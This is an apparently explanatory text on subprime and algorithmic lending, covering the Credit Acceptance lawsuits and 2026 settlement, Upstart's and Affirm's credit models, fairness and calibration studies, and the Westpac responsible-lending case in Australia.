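The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces consumer finance law, and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, jointly sued Credit Acceptance. Their complaint covered about 1.9 million people who borrowed between November 2015 and April 2021. The agencies' press release, *CFPB and New York Attorney General Sue Credit Acceptance*, states that on almost four in ten loans the company predicted it would not collect the full amount financed. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Files Amicus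 Brief Supporting CFPB Enforcement Action against Credit Acceptance Corporation* puts the figure at 39%.

The amount financed excludes interest, so a bank that had lent those sums in cash would have expected to lose money on all of these loans. Credit Acceptance could expect a profit because it had paid the dealers less than the borrowers owed.

Auto Remarketing's *Credit Acceptance responds to suit by CFPB & NY AG* reports that officials said the company projected "down to the penny" what it could extract through instalments, late fees, repossession, debt collection and wage deductions. They described one borrower who had paid more than $7,600 when the company repossessed her car, sold it and sued her for over $7,500 more. They also alleged that the company eventually repossessed nearly half of the cars it financed in New York, according to amNewYork's *AG James sues auto lender Credit Acceptance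 Corp*.

One of the agencies' two main legal claims was deception about the price of credit. The interest rate stated in contracts averaged 22%, but the agencies argued that the true cost was higher because the company's system pushed dealers to charge more for the car when the borrower was likely to pay badly. They relied heavily on the contract of a Michigan customer, "Ms. B". The figures from that contract appear in the company's reply, Credit Acceptance (2023).

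In that contract, Ms. B agreed to pay $8,195 for a 2009 Pontiac. A service contract covering some repairs, plus taxes and fees, brought the total to $10,542. She paid $2,250 down and financed $8,292 at 23.99% for 51 months. Credit Acceptance gave the dealer $5,614, so with the down payment the dealer received $7,864. The agencies treated $7,864 as the real cash price and called the remaining $2,678 a hidden charge for credit. Counting all of it as interest would raise her APR from 23.99% to about 48%.

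The agencies calculated that 84% of the company's New York loans exceeded the state's 25% limit on interest, according to American Banker's *CFPB, New York AG sue auto lender Credit Acceptance for deceiving borrowers*. They also alleged that dealers hid add-on products, such as service contracts, from buyers. Roughly 90% of the loans included at least one such product.

The agencies' other claim was that the company's lending was abusive under a 2010 federal law, which prohibits lenders from taking unreasonable advantage of consumers who do not understand a product's risks or cannot protect their own interests. They said the company could see from its score how loans like these usually ended, but neither told borrowers nor used the score to check whether they could pay.

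*Credit Acceptance Reaches $710M Predatory Auto Lending Settlement With Most States* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes a mother of two who earned $950 a month and took a loan with monthly payments of $260. The company collected $8,400 from her and repossessed the car twice. She is probably Ms. B, whose instalment was $260.81. If so, Credit Acceptance collected one and a half times its advance on a loan whose payments took more than a quarter of her income.

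### The company's defence

Credit Acceptance called the complaint baseless and in March 2023 asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the alleged conduct would not have broken the law even if it had occurred.

Credit Acceptance replied to the hidden-charge claim that the dealer and the buyer agree on the price before the company has any contact with the buyer. It argued that, under federal disclosure law, a car's price contains a hidden finance charge only if the dealer would have charged a cash buyer less, and that the agencies had not identified a single case of this. An appeals court had already rejected an attempt to prove such charges by comparing prices with a trade guide. Ms. B had also signed a statement that the dealer had not quoted her a lower cash price. These are strong legal points, and an analysis on JD Supra, a site for law firms' commentary, also considered the complaint's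 legal theories untested and expected several obstacles to prove insurmountable. Still, a dealer who knows that the lender will pay only two thirds of the amount financed has an obvious reason to raise the price, even if no cash buyer ever asks for a quote.

The company also denied any duty to reveal the score, arguing that the score determines only what the dealer receives and affects neither the borrower's contract nor the approval decision. But it told investors in its *Form 10-K* that dealers can use the scoring system to "optimize the structure of each transaction" before the sale. A dealer who sees a low advance can ask for a larger down payment or a higher price, so the score can affect the borrower's terms indirectly. Never refusing a borrower because of a low score is also much of what the agencies complained about.

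Credit Acceptance pointed out that it verified every borrower's income and capped the monthly payment as a share of it, although no federal law requires car finance companies to check whether borrowers can repay. It did not have to ask about a borrower's other debts and expenses, and it maintained that borrowers are the best judges of whether they can afford a payment. It added that if a risk of non-payment made a loan abusive, "consumer finance would cease to exist".

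The lender knows how hundreds of thousands of similar loans turned out, though borrowers know their own budgets better. Regular payday borrowers in Indiana seem to have learned from experience, but few people buy a car on credit often enough to do the same, so many may be too optimistic about a five-year loan.

Some borrowers clearly gain. The chief executive's letter describes a woman in Oklahoma who had lost her licence and her car and depended on public transport until a loan got her driving again. A car can help a borrower keep a job, much as the South African loans seem to have done, but the borrower can lose that job if the lender repossesses the car. Neither the agencies nor the company published a comparison of borrowers with similar people who did not get a loan, so the average effect is unknown.

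The parties settled before the court decided which side was right about the law. The court paused the case in August 2023 while the Supreme Court considered whether the CFPB's funding was constitutional, a challenge that Credit Acceptance had also raised. The Supreme Court upheld the funding, and the case resumed in July 2024. The CFPB withdrew in April 2025, according to its *Credit Acceptance Corporation* page, and New York continued alone. The judge had still not ruled on Credit Acceptance's motion when the company filed its *Form 10-K* in February 2026. By June, Hill (2026) was reporting in *Auto Lender, NY Near Deal To End 'Predatory' Loan Suit* that a settlement was close.

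### The 2026 settlement

On 17 September 2026, Credit Acceptance settled with 40 states and Washington, D.C., ending the New York lawsuit and a separate investigation by the other states. The company denied wrongdoing, and no court has found that it deceived or abused its customers.

The company agreed to pay $60 million to borrowers and about $15 million to the states. It also agreed to forgive $634 million owed by more than 55,000 people who borrowed between November 2015 and November 2025, an average of about $11,500 each. The Connecticut Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Tong Announces Settlement with Credit Acceptance Corporation* (2026), says that $388 million of the debt relief goes to people whose cars the company had repossessed. The other $246 million lets borrowers keep their cars.

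The settlement costs Credit Acceptance much less than the $710 million headline figure. The cash payments equal about 12 days of its 2025 revenue, and it would never have collected much of the forgiven debt. The debt relief is worth more to the borrowers, who no longer face lawsuits over that debt.

Several terms change how the company lends in future:

- It must warn certain borrowers before they sign that loans like theirs carry a high risk of default, and tell them what the car is worth.
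- If certain risky loans fail within 12 or 18 months, it must forgive 95% of the debt and may not sue for the rest. This lasts five years.
- For certain borrowers, the price of the car may not exceed 109% of its retail book value. This lasts seven years.
- It must stop dealers from raising prices because of a buyer's poor credit or charging more than the advertised price.

Forgiving debt when borrowers default early raises the lender's loss on those loans, which should make it more cautious. In the invented example, suppose the relief applied to what the borrower owed after the auction. If she stopped paying after six payments, the lender would lose about $760 instead of $300. In the group where a third of borrowers repay and the rest stop after six payments, the lender's average gain would fall from $2,200 to about $1,900 a loan, so it would still want to make those loans. A borrower who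 stopped after 20 payments would get no relief.

The price cap probably matters more, because it limits how much the dealer can make up for a low advance by charging more for the car. The warnings may help too, although better information about fees did not lead phone borrowers in Malawi to borrow less. The terms the attorneys general announced do not include a British-style affordability assessment, so a borrower with $950 a month could presumably still get a loan like Ms. B's if the car were reasonably priced and she signed after reading the warning.

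### Massachusetts in 2021 and Santander in 2020

Massachusetts had already settled with Credit Acceptance in September 2021 over claims of predatory lending and deceptive debt collection. The company agreed to pay $27.2 million into an independent trust, mostly to compensate borrowers, and to change some of its practices in the state, according to The Capitol Forum's *Credit Acceptance Corporation* (2021). It also had to relieve thousands of borrowers of debt and have credit bureaus delete certain records, as American Banker's *Subprime auto lender reaches $27M settlement with Massachusetts AG* reports. Mother Jones' *New York Teams Up With the Feds to Sue Subprime Auto King* (2023) put the number of eligible buyers at more than 3,000, which works out to up to $9,000 each. The 2026 settlement, on behalf of 41 jurisdictions, pays less than three times as much in cash but forgives far more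 debt.

The Massachusetts agreement bound Credit Acceptance only in that state. The company kept using the same kind of forecast to price loans in other states, and the 2026 settlement covers loans made in the four years after the agreement.

Santander Consumer, another large lender to car buyers with poor credit, settled with 34 attorneys general in May 2020. The attorneys general valued the settlement at about $550 million, most of which was also forgiven debt. The states alleged that Santander's credit-scoring models had identified groups of borrowers likely to default, and that it still gave them loans that were large compared with the car's value and their income. Santander did not admit wrongdoing.

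Santander's models predicted default, while Credit Acceptance's predicted collections both before and after default. The states could make much the same accusation against both companies, because each had a record of which loans it expected to go badly. They asked for a stronger remedy from Santander, which had to consider the borrower's actual debts and refuse any loan that would push the borrower's monthly budget below zero. That rule would stop some loans that a warning and a price cap would allow.

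### When a lender's own forecast becomes evidence

According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Credit Acceptance Corporation to pay $75 million, forgive $630 million* (2026), the states accused Credit Acceptance of making loans that it "knew or should have known" borrowers could not afford. Such knowledge is usually hard to prove, because a loan officer who approves a bad loan can say that the borrower seemed reliable. But Credit Acceptance calculated how much it expected to collect on every loan before it paid the dealer, and kept the figure on file. The Illinois Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Raoul Announces $694 Million Multistate Settlement With Subprime Auto Lender* (2026), emphasised that the company had predicted that some borrowers would not repay even the principal.

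A low forecast is imperfect evidence about any one borrower, since some people with low scores repay in full. Every lender to people with poor credit expects some defaults, so a rule that treated that expectation as proof of guilt would end this kind of lending, as Credit Acceptance argued. The states' emphasis on loans expected to return less than the principal is more workable, because most lenders would refuse those loans at any ordinary price.

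A high forecast doesn't show that a loan is safe for the borrower. Credit Acceptance includes money from repossession and lawsuits in its forecasts, so tougher collection raises the forecast while making default worse for the customer. The British payday customer who repaid £295 and then could not pay her rent would have had an almost perfect score on this measure, so a regulator who examined only loans with low forecasts would miss her.

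Credit Acceptance had to forecast collections explicitly because it used the forecast to set the advance. A lender that trained a model directly on profit could approve the same people without calculating how many would default, and investigators would find only a list of profitable customers. Accounting rules partly close this gap by requiring American lenders to estimate, when they take on a loan, the payments they don't expect to receive. But a lender can make those estimates for large groups of loans, so they are much weaker evidence of what it knew about a customer like Ms. B. Regulators could also require a lender with a profit model to record each approved borrower's probability of default.

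## Upstart and Affirm: approving people whom credit scores reject

Credit Acceptance expected many of its customers to default and priced their loans accordingly. Upstart, an American company whose software decides personal loans for banks, claims by contrast that many people with low credit scores will repay, and that other lenders refuse or overcharge them by mistake. Affirm, which lends to shoppers at the checkout, began making a similar claim about a new model in September 2026.

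This kind of lending differs from exploitation in that the newly approved borrowers default less often than their old scores implied and pay less than those scores would have allowed. Lending to people like applicant B meets neither condition. A lender could also identify the safe borrowers but keep charging them as if they were risky, because few competitors want them. Its default rate would be low, but its customers would gain much less.

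### How Upstart sets a price

Banks that use Upstart's platform make the loans. They keep some, and institutional investors buy many of the others. In 2021 these banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion, according to the CFPB. The loans are unsecured, and most borrowers use them to pay off credit cards or other debts.

*Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) gives the fullest account of the model, based on Upstart's records of 770,523 loans made between 2014 and early 2021. Carmichael worked at Upstart, though the data agreement aimed to keep the researchers independent. The average borrower had a credit score of 653, just below the 660 that many banks require, and borrowed $11,700 for four years at 22% APR, which comes to about $370 a month and $6,000 in total interest.

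Upstart's model estimates each applicant's probability of default. Like a scorecard, it uses the credit report, but it also uses the applicant's education, type of job, reason for borrowing and the device they apply on. Among applicants with the same credit report, education and device can each change the estimate by about 4 percentage points, compared with an average estimate of 22%. The model is a random forest, a machine-learning technique that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

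The software then converts the probability into an interest rate and refuses the application if the rate would exceed about 36%, the legal limit. Upstart also had fixed rules for refusing people with credit scores below 600, debt payments above half their income, or a bankruptcy in the previous three years.

Upstart uses its model to estimate default risk and price loans accordingly. Unlike the profit model that Dobbie and colleagues trained on British loans, it doesn't select for borrowers who are profitable because they pay late or borrow repeatedly.

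### The CFPB's letter and Upstart's own figures

In September 2017 the CFPB issued its first no-action letter, promising not to take legal action under discrimination law over how Upstart's model used unusual data and machine learning. In return, Upstart agreed to study risks to consumers and to compare its model regularly with one that used only standard credit information and no machine learning.

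The CFPB reported in August 2019, in *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter*, that Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the traditional model. The average APR on approved loans was 16% lower, so that, for example, an average rate of 25% would have become 21%. People with credit scores from 620 to 660 were about twice as likely to be approved, and people with incomes under $50,000 were 13% more likely.

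Upstart produced these figures from its own simulations, and the CFPB stated that it had not replicated them, but Upstart announced them with the words "According to the CFPB". The figures cover approvals and prices but omit the other half of the test, which is whether the extra borrowers repaid. The two models also approved different people, so the average APR could have fallen partly because Upstart's model rejected some of the riskiest borrowers whom the traditional model would have accepted at high rates.

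A second letter, in November 2020, required Upstart to notify the CFPB before making significant changes to the model. In April 2022 Upstart told the agency that it wanted to add many new variables. The CFPB asked for more time to review them, and Upstart asked to end the arrangement instead. It wanted to make the changes promptly because the market had changed, according to a lawyers' account in Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022). The CFPB ended the letter that June. Advance review may therefore delay urgent fixes to a model that is going wrong.

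### Did the low-score borrowers repay?

Di Maggio and colleagues found that, among borrowers Upstart approved, those with credit scores of 620 defaulted about as often as those with scores of 660. But Upstart's own risk estimate separated safer from riskier borrowers at every credit score level.

The flat pattern is what one would expect if the model were finding safe borrowers whom the score misjudged. It doesn't prove that credit scores are useless, because Upstart approved someone with a score of 620 only if the rest of the application looked good. Its low-score customers were therefore stronger applicants than low-score people in general.

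The published version of *Invisible Primes* reports that Upstart's platform approves 15% to 30% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models reject, and offers them lower rates. To estimate who would otherwise have been refused, the researchers used the traditional model that Upstart had built for its reports to the CFPB. This is a demanding comparison because that model uses more than 1,400 variables from credit reports. A large bank that shared its rules with the researchers used little more than the credit score and the debt-to-income ratio, and would have refused everyone with a score below 660.

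Both models set an APR from a borrower's estimated risk and reject anyone whose APR would be above about 36%. People whom only Upstart approves therefore almost automatically get a lower rate than the traditional model would have set, though it could still be a high one, such as 35%. Low-score borrowers whom both models would approve are stronger evidence on price, because they too would have paid significantly more under the traditional model.

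Upstart's model was more accurate than the traditional one, by a useful but modest margin. The chance of ranking a random bad loan as riskier than a random good one was 60% for the traditional model, 64% once the researchers added the unusual data, and 66% for Upstart's model. About two thirds of the improvement came from the data and one third from the technique. Random guessing would score 50%, so even Upstart's model made many mistakes.

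The term "invisible primes" also overstates the creditworthiness of the average Upstart customer, whose estimated 22% chance of default is well above the 17% at which B1 starts to lose on average. The label does fit some approved borrowers, who were much safer than this.

### What happened to the borrowers

Upstart kept checking the credit reports of refused applicants for up to a year, so the researchers could compare them with similar people who got loans. Among people with scores below 660, those who got loans were slightly less likely to fall behind on a credit card. The paper gives the difference as 1.2 percentage points in one passage and 2.8 in another, compared with an average of 14% to 17%. Those who got loans were also 0.7 points more likely to take out a first mortgage, compared with an average of 3.5%.

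Refused applicants may have differed from approved ones in ways the data did not record, so the researchers compared people on either side of two of Upstart's rules, the debt limit and the bankruptcy rule, much as Gathergood and colleagues did with payday lenders' cut-offs. At the debt limit, getting a loan appeared to cut card defaults by about 20 percentage points and raise the chance of a mortgage by 13 percentage points.

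Those effects are too large to take literally. A fall of 20 points exceeds the average default rate, though people with so much debt may have been in worse financial trouble than most. Only about one in five applicants just inside the debt limit got a loan, so small differences between applicants on either side of the limit produce large estimated effects.

The choice of outcome also makes the loans look good. Most of these borrowers used the money to pay off credit cards, so we would expect them to fall behind on cards less often in the following year. The measure doesn't include default on the Upstart loan itself, which had about three years left when the study's follow-up ended.

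In *Fintech Borrowers*, however, Di Maggio and Yao found that customers of online lenders in general were significantly more likely to default than neighbours with the same characteristics who borrowed from traditional lenders. The online lenders' customers also saved on interest only briefly, because their debts grew again. Upstart may be better than the average online lender at choosing borrowers. But refinancing a credit card helps only if the borrower doesn't run up the balance again, and one year is probably too short to find out whether borrowers will.

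### When the economy turned

A model can rank people correctly and still be miscalibrated, meaning that it gets the level of risk wrong. For example, it might give two applicants a 10% and a 15% chance of default when the true figures are 13% and 20%. Underestimating risk this way doesn't affect the usual measure of ranking accuracy, but it makes the lender charge every borrower too little and approve some people whose true risk is above its cut-off.

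The American government gave households large payments during the pandemic, and more borrowers than usual kept up with their loans. Once the payments stopped, past repayment was a poor guide to future repayment. In Upstart's *UPST Q1 2022 Earnings Call* (2022), executives said that most loans made after the pandemic began had done much better than expected, but that the abrupt end of government support had caused some of the more recent loans to do worse. S&P Global (2022) reported that an analyst at Wedbush Securities had downgraded Upstart's shares in March 2022 because late payments were rising on pools of its 2021 loans.

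The damage differed between banks and institutional investors. In a later review of loans made from 2018 to 2021, Upstart grouped the loans by quarter and forecast that every group kept by banks would meet or beat its target return. For institutional investors, who accepted a wider range of risk, it expected 12 groups to beat the target and five to fall short. An investor who had bought equal amounts of every group could still expect 9.8% a year before costs.

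KBRA (2026), a credit rating agency, reported that a pool of Upstart loans sold in September 2021 had repaid all $671 million of its rated notes by April 2026. The next month, it reported full repayment of another $522 million of notes, from November 2021. Other investors in such deals normally agree to absorb losses before the noteholders do, so the notes could be fully repaid even if many more borrowers defaulted than the model predicted.

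Upstart's shareholders sued for more than $2.2 billion in damages, alleging that the company had misled them about the model's reliability as the market weakened. In September 2023 a judge dismissed the claims against an early investor, according to Willkie (2023), the law firm that defended the investor.

The harm to borrowers is harder to find, but a small example shows why it may have been greater than the harm to the lender. In it, a $1,000 loan costs the lender $50 to fund and handle, and a default loses the lender $600. The model estimates a 15% chance of default, and the lender charges $190 in interest. As before, B1 gains $200 by repaying and loses $1,000 by defaulting.

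| | Model's estimate: 15% | True risk: 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's expected profit | $21.50 | −$18 |
| B1's expected gain | $20 | −$40 |

The error turns a loan that would help both sides into one that harms both. The lender can spread its loss over thousands of loans and raise its prices next month, but B1 has only one loan and can't renegotiate it. Low-score borrowers were probably concentrated in the riskier loans that institutions bought, so the people the new model had let in would have been the most exposed. But Di Maggio and colleagues' data end in March 2021, and nobody seems to have published a study of how the following year's borrowers fared.

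Upstart made the opposite error in 2025. The company told investors that its latest model, Model 22, "overreacted" to signs of a weaker economy and approved too few people. Its shares fell about 10%, and a shareholder sued in April 2026, according to The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026). This is at least the second such suit over the company's algorithms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026).

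The loans that Upstart made performed well. Upstart (2026) reported that eight recent quarterly groups of loans had returned an average of 7.09 percentage points more than American government bonds. The investors who bought those loans had no reason to complain that Upstart was too cautious, but its shareholders did, because Upstart earns fees on each loan. So did the applicants it refused, who would not have known why they were refused. Pressure from shareholders can therefore push a lender to be too cautious or too lax, depending on which has just hurt them.

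### Machines against human underwriters

The Upstart evidence compares one model with another, while *Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, compares an algorithm with human underwriters in car lending. The study randomly assigned applications to one or the other, so both handled similar applicants. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, and the algorithm's advantage came from riskier and more complicated ones.

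Profit rose while defaults fell. If the algorithm had made its money from people who could not repay, defaults would have risen. The experiment is much stronger evidence on this point than any comparison of lenders. However, it doesn't show how borrowers fared or whether the algorithm widened access to credit, since defaults among approved loans could have fallen because it refused more people.

### Why a better model also creates losers

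Better prediction doesn't lower everyone's estimated risk. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues make this point in *Predictably Unequal?*, a study of American mortgages. If the old model treats 100 people as identical and estimates their risk correctly on average, then

old estimate = average of the new estimates for the same people

A model with more information can only spread the estimates out around the old figure, so if it lowers some people's estimated risk, it must raise others'.

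The table compares two groups of 100 applicants for the same $1,000 loan, with a cut-off of 15%. Each loan costs the lender $50, and a default costs it another $600. The last column gives the lender's break-even interest, (cost + p × loss) ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability of default.

| | Probability of default | Decision | Break-even interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1, old model** (100 people) | 12% | Approve | $139 |
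| New model, 60 of them | 5% | Approve | $84 |
| New model, 40 of them | 22.5% | Refuse | $239 |
| **Group 2, old model** (100 people) | 20% | Refuse | $213 |
| New model, 50 of them | 10% | Approve | $122 |
| New model, 50 of them | 30% | Refuse | $329 |

The old model approves 100 people, of whom 12 default. The new one approves 110, of whom 8 default. The 50 newly approved people pass both parts of the test, because they default half as often as the old model predicted and pay less than it would have charged them.

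This improvement means that 40 people lose access to loans. Whether that leaves them worse off depends on how much a default would harm them. At their 22.5% default rate, someone like B1 loses $70 on average from the loan and is better off refused, while someone like B2 gains about $88 and is worse off refused. Of the 40, 31 would have repaid.

A lender that varies its prices may keep the 40 people and charge them $100 more than before. Then nobody loses access, but the riskiest people get the most expensive loans, and the higher price may itself cause some defaults. Group 1's average break-even price also rises slightly, from $139 to $146, because the price rises faster than the risk.

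Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers gained less from the better model than White borrowers did. At Upstart, the people whom only the traditional model would have approved were older, had longer credit histories and were less likely to have been to college. Those who got a personal loan elsewhere later did worse financially than Upstart's borrowers, so Upstart's model seems to have been right about their risk on average.

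### Lower cut-offs for poorer areas

If a single cut-off excludes too many good borrowers in poor neighbourhoods, a lender could use a lower one there. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *One Threshold Doesn’t Fit All*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia study, using a random sample of American credit files. They counted an area as lower-income if its median income was below 80% of the median for the surrounding city region, and defined default as falling at least 90 days behind on any account within two years.

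When everyone faced the same cut-off, people who would repay had a 91% chance of approval in richer areas and an 85% chance in poorer ones. The models are less accurate for people in poorer areas, so more people there who would repay fall below the cut-off. A lower cut-off for the poorer areas closed the gap. The share of residents there who got a loan and repaid rose from 58.6% to 68.2%, and the share who got a loan and defaulted rose from 2.3% to 4.1%.

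Looser standards therefore nearly doubled the number of approved people who defaulted, though they helped many more. On these figures, about 16% of the additional borrowers defaulted, compared with 4% of those already approved. The true share is probably higher, because Meursault and colleagues estimate that the change reduced lenders' profits. They assume that one default costs a lender as much as it earns on four good loans, so extra lending loses money only if more than 20% of the extra borrowers default.

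A more accurate model offset the cost. On a scale where the best possible profit in the simulation is 1,000, a logistic regression with a single cut-off scored a little under 990. A machine-learning model with a lower cut-off for poorer areas scored just under 995 and also closed the gap. A lender could therefore adopt both changes and still earn more, although American fair-lending law may not allow cut-offs based on neighbourhood.

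The simulation uses people's records on existing accounts to determine who would have defaulted, so it assumes that a new loan wouldn't change how they behave. The British payday study found that loans made borrowers miss payments elsewhere. If that happened here, the lower cut-off would do more harm than the simulation suggests.

### Who gets the wrong price

Miscalibration can also affect one group of borrowers and not another. In *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, Coots, Nyarko and colleagues (2025) studied 79,251 three-year loans that a large American online platform made in 2019. They calculated the yearly return on each group's loans. Lenders may not collect data on race or gender, so they inferred both from borrowers' names and addresses.

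| Borrowers | Yearly return to the lender |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

If a lender judges risk accurately and wants the same return from every borrower, these figures should be about equal. But this lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, so loans to Black borrowers and men, who defaulted more, should have been more profitable than average.

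The lender would not share its risk score, so the researchers trained their own model on the same information. Their model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women. Among borrowers whom the lender charged the same APR, Black borrowers also defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

Coots and colleagues conclude that Black borrowers received favourable terms. Underestimating their risk did make their loans cheaper, but it also led the lender to approve people it would have refused had it known their true risk. The researchers estimate that a model with accurate risk figures for each group would lower the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and charge them 0.8 points more. Presumably some of those extra approvals helped borrowers and others harmed people who could not afford the loan. Women paid more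 than their risk justified, and some who would have repaid were refused. A lender could correct the errors for both groups by putting race and gender into the model, but American law forbids it.

### Affirm's new model

Affirm lends shoppers the price of a purchase, which they repay in instalments. In September 2026 it began using a new model at American checkouts. PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026), a payments trade press report, describes it as a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots. The model learns from the order and timing of events in a person's credit history as well as from summary figures. According to the report, it approves people whom Affirm's older models declined, including some with no score from FICO, the main American scoring company.

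The order of events in a credit history can matter a good deal. PYMNTS's *Affirm Bets on Where Borrowers Are Headed* (2026), which introduces an interview with Affirm's president, Libor Michalek, gives the example of someone who had a bad year, left a few bills unpaid and saw their credit score fall. Such a person may have missed four payments in a row and then paid everything on time for eighteen months, but a simple count of missed payments would treat them the same as someone who paid on time for eighteen months and then missed four. Ordinary credit scores do give recent trouble more weight, but they still reduce a long history to a few summaries. A model that uses the whole sequence can find patterns those summaries leave out.

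In January 2026 Affirm announced that it was using account balances and cash flow for some customers, including those who had linked a bank account. It makes a new decision for each purchase based partly on how the customer repaid earlier ones, which gives it some of the advantage that African phone lenders get from small first loans. Bank data may also bring it closer to an affordability assessment, since the data show how much money is left at the end of the month. However, a customer who passes the check for each purchase can still build up more instalments in total than they can manage.

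Affirm's approvals are consistent with either of the two kinds of lending. Telling which kind they are would require the default rate of the people whom only the new model accepts, and the interest rates they pay. For customers without a credit score, Affirm could run its previous model on the same applications and compare that model's predictions with whether borrowers repaid. Interest rates matter because newly qualifying for an interest-free loan is quite different from newly qualifying for a high-rate one. PYMNTS's *Chime and Affirm Show the Trade-Offs Behind Credit Growth* (2026) reports that purchases on Affirm's debit card reached $3.3 billion in a quarter, and that most loans made through the card have carried interest.

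The model also hasn't yet been used through a change in the economy. The first year-long loans it approved won't reach the end of their terms until September 2027, and Upstart's 2021 loans looked good for their first few months too.

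## The Westpac case in Australia: a responsible-lending law applied by a computer

Upstart and Affirm use their models mainly to estimate the risk to the lender. The National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 requires Australian lenders to assess the risk to the borrower as well. Between December 2011 and March 2015, Westpac, one of the country's largest banks, relied on software for this assessment on 261,987 home loans. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates consumer lending, sued the bank over all of those loans and lost.

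### A duty to assess and a duty about results

Before making a loan, an Australian lender must make reasonable inquiries about the borrower's finances and aims, take reasonable steps to verify the finances, and assess whether the loan is "unsuitable". A loan is unsuitable if it doesn't meet the borrower's aims, or if the borrower is likely to be unable to repay it without substantial hardship. Having to sell one's home normally counts as substantial hardship. Lenders may not make unsuitable loans, a firmer rule than the British requirement to have "proper regard" to affordability.

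The Act therefore requires lenders to assess whether a loan is unsuitable and prohibits them from making unsuitable loans, with a separate penalty for each breach. ASIC's *Regulatory Guide 209* (2019), the regulator's guidance for lenders, states that a lender who carries out the assessment still breaks the law if the loan is in fact unsuitable. In the Westpac case, ASIC did not try to prove that any of the loans was unsuitable, so the court had to decide whether Westpac's method was so poor that, legally, the bank had made no assessment.

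### What the software did with people's spending

Applicants filled in a form that asked for their monthly spending on groceries, transport, childcare, insurance and so on. As the trial judge, Perram, explained in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation (Liability Trial)* (2019), staff entered the answers into a system of more than 200 rules, which conditionally approved the application, declined it or sent it to a credit officer. The main test of affordability was

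monthly surplus = income − (loan repayments + other commitments + benchmark living costs)

Westpac calculated the repayments at an interest rate 1.56 to 2.16 percentage points higher than the current one, as a buffer against rate rises. Other commitments included rent, child maintenance and existing debts. A shortfall of more than $400 triggered the rule, as did any shortfall if the borrower needed mortgage insurance.

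The living costs in this formula came from the Household Expenditure Measure, a statistical benchmark, rather than from the applicant's own spending. A University of Melbourne institute first published the benchmark in 2011. Banks' risk managers had wanted a replacement for an older poverty index based on American data from the 1960s. For each type of household, the benchmark adds median spending on basics such as groceries and utilities to 25th-percentile spending on extras such as restaurant meals, an amount that three quarters of households exceed. It leaves out spending such as overseas travel.

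Westpac used the applicant's declared spending in a different rule. If that spending exceeded 70% of income, a credit officer reviewed the application. The rule did not depend on the size of the loan.

### Two households

Suppose two couples in the same city, each with two children, each apply to borrow $450,000 over 30 years at 5%. The repayment is about $2,420 a month, or roughly $3,000 with a two-point buffer added to the interest rate. The version of the benchmark that Westpac used did not vary with income, so both couples get the same figure for living costs.

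| Dollars a month | Household A | Household B |
|---|---|---|
| Income after tax | 6,800 | 5,700 |
| Repayments, with buffer | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Other debts | 400 | 400 |
| Benchmark living costs | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Declared living costs | 3,900 | 2,000 |
| **Surplus using the benchmark** | **+600** | **−500** |
| **Surplus using declared costs** | **−500** | **+300** |

The software approves A, whose own figures show a shortfall, and stops B, whose own figures show a surplus. The 70% rule doesn't stop A, because A's declared spending is 57% of income. A could have declared up to $4,760 in spending and still passed, although spending that much would have left a shortfall of $1,360.

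Whether the loan would harm A depends on what A spends the extra $1,100 on. The family can cut back if it goes on eating out, but not if it pays for a child's medical care. A would seem fine at first, with about $80 left each month at the actual rate of 5%, but a half-point rise would create a shortfall.

### The 2019 judgment for Westpac

Westpac first offered to settle for A$35 million, about $134 a loan, but Perram rejected the settlement in November 2018, according to Banking Day's *Appeal lands on ASIC Westpac lending beef*. ASIC had named several loans as unsuitable, but dropped those allegations the day before the trial. It also accepted that Westpac could lawfully use the benchmark and did not have to use every figure it collected. ASIC then argued only that, by leaving declared living costs out of the formula, Westpac had assessed a hypothetical household instead of the actual borrower.

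Perram rejected this on the facts, because the 70% rule did use the declared costs, and on the law. The Act requires a lender to answer whether the borrower can repay, and whether repaying would cause substantial hardship, but doesn't prescribe how. Current spending doesn't settle either question, since people can economise. In Perram's example, someone who dines on Wagyu beef and fine shiraz can eat more cheaply to keep a new home. He concluded that a lender "may do what it wants in the assessment process" as long as it doesn't make unsuitable loans. An assessment would be invalid only if the lender had asked itself something other than the Act's two questions.

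Consumer groups were dismayed by the decision. In Consumer Action's *Time to implement Hayne recommended law reform following court decision*, Karen Cox of the Financial Rights Legal Centre called it "incredibly disappointing" and warned that banks could go on making loans that people could not sustain. Perram was right that a family's total spending on food or bills doesn't show what they could give up, which is a reason for lenders to ask them. He noted that ASIC had not accused Westpac of failing to make such inquiries. A case based on the duty to inquire might have gone better for borrowers like A.

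### The 2020 appeal, decided by two judges to one

The Full Federal Court dismissed ASIC's appeal in June 2020. The three opinions in Middleton, Gleeson and Lee's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation* (2020) differ over how much freedom the word "assess" gives a lender.

Middleton, who would have found against Westpac, argued that Parliament required an assessment to stop harmful loans before anyone signed them, because a penalty for an unsuitable loan comes after some of the damage has happened. The assessment therefore has to concern the particular borrower, who may be unwilling or unable to give up what the average household could. Middleton also distinguished credit risk from unsuitability. A bank may learn that the risk of default is acceptable to it by comparing someone's income with typical household spending, but prudent lenders had always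 checked that, and the Act was meant to require more.

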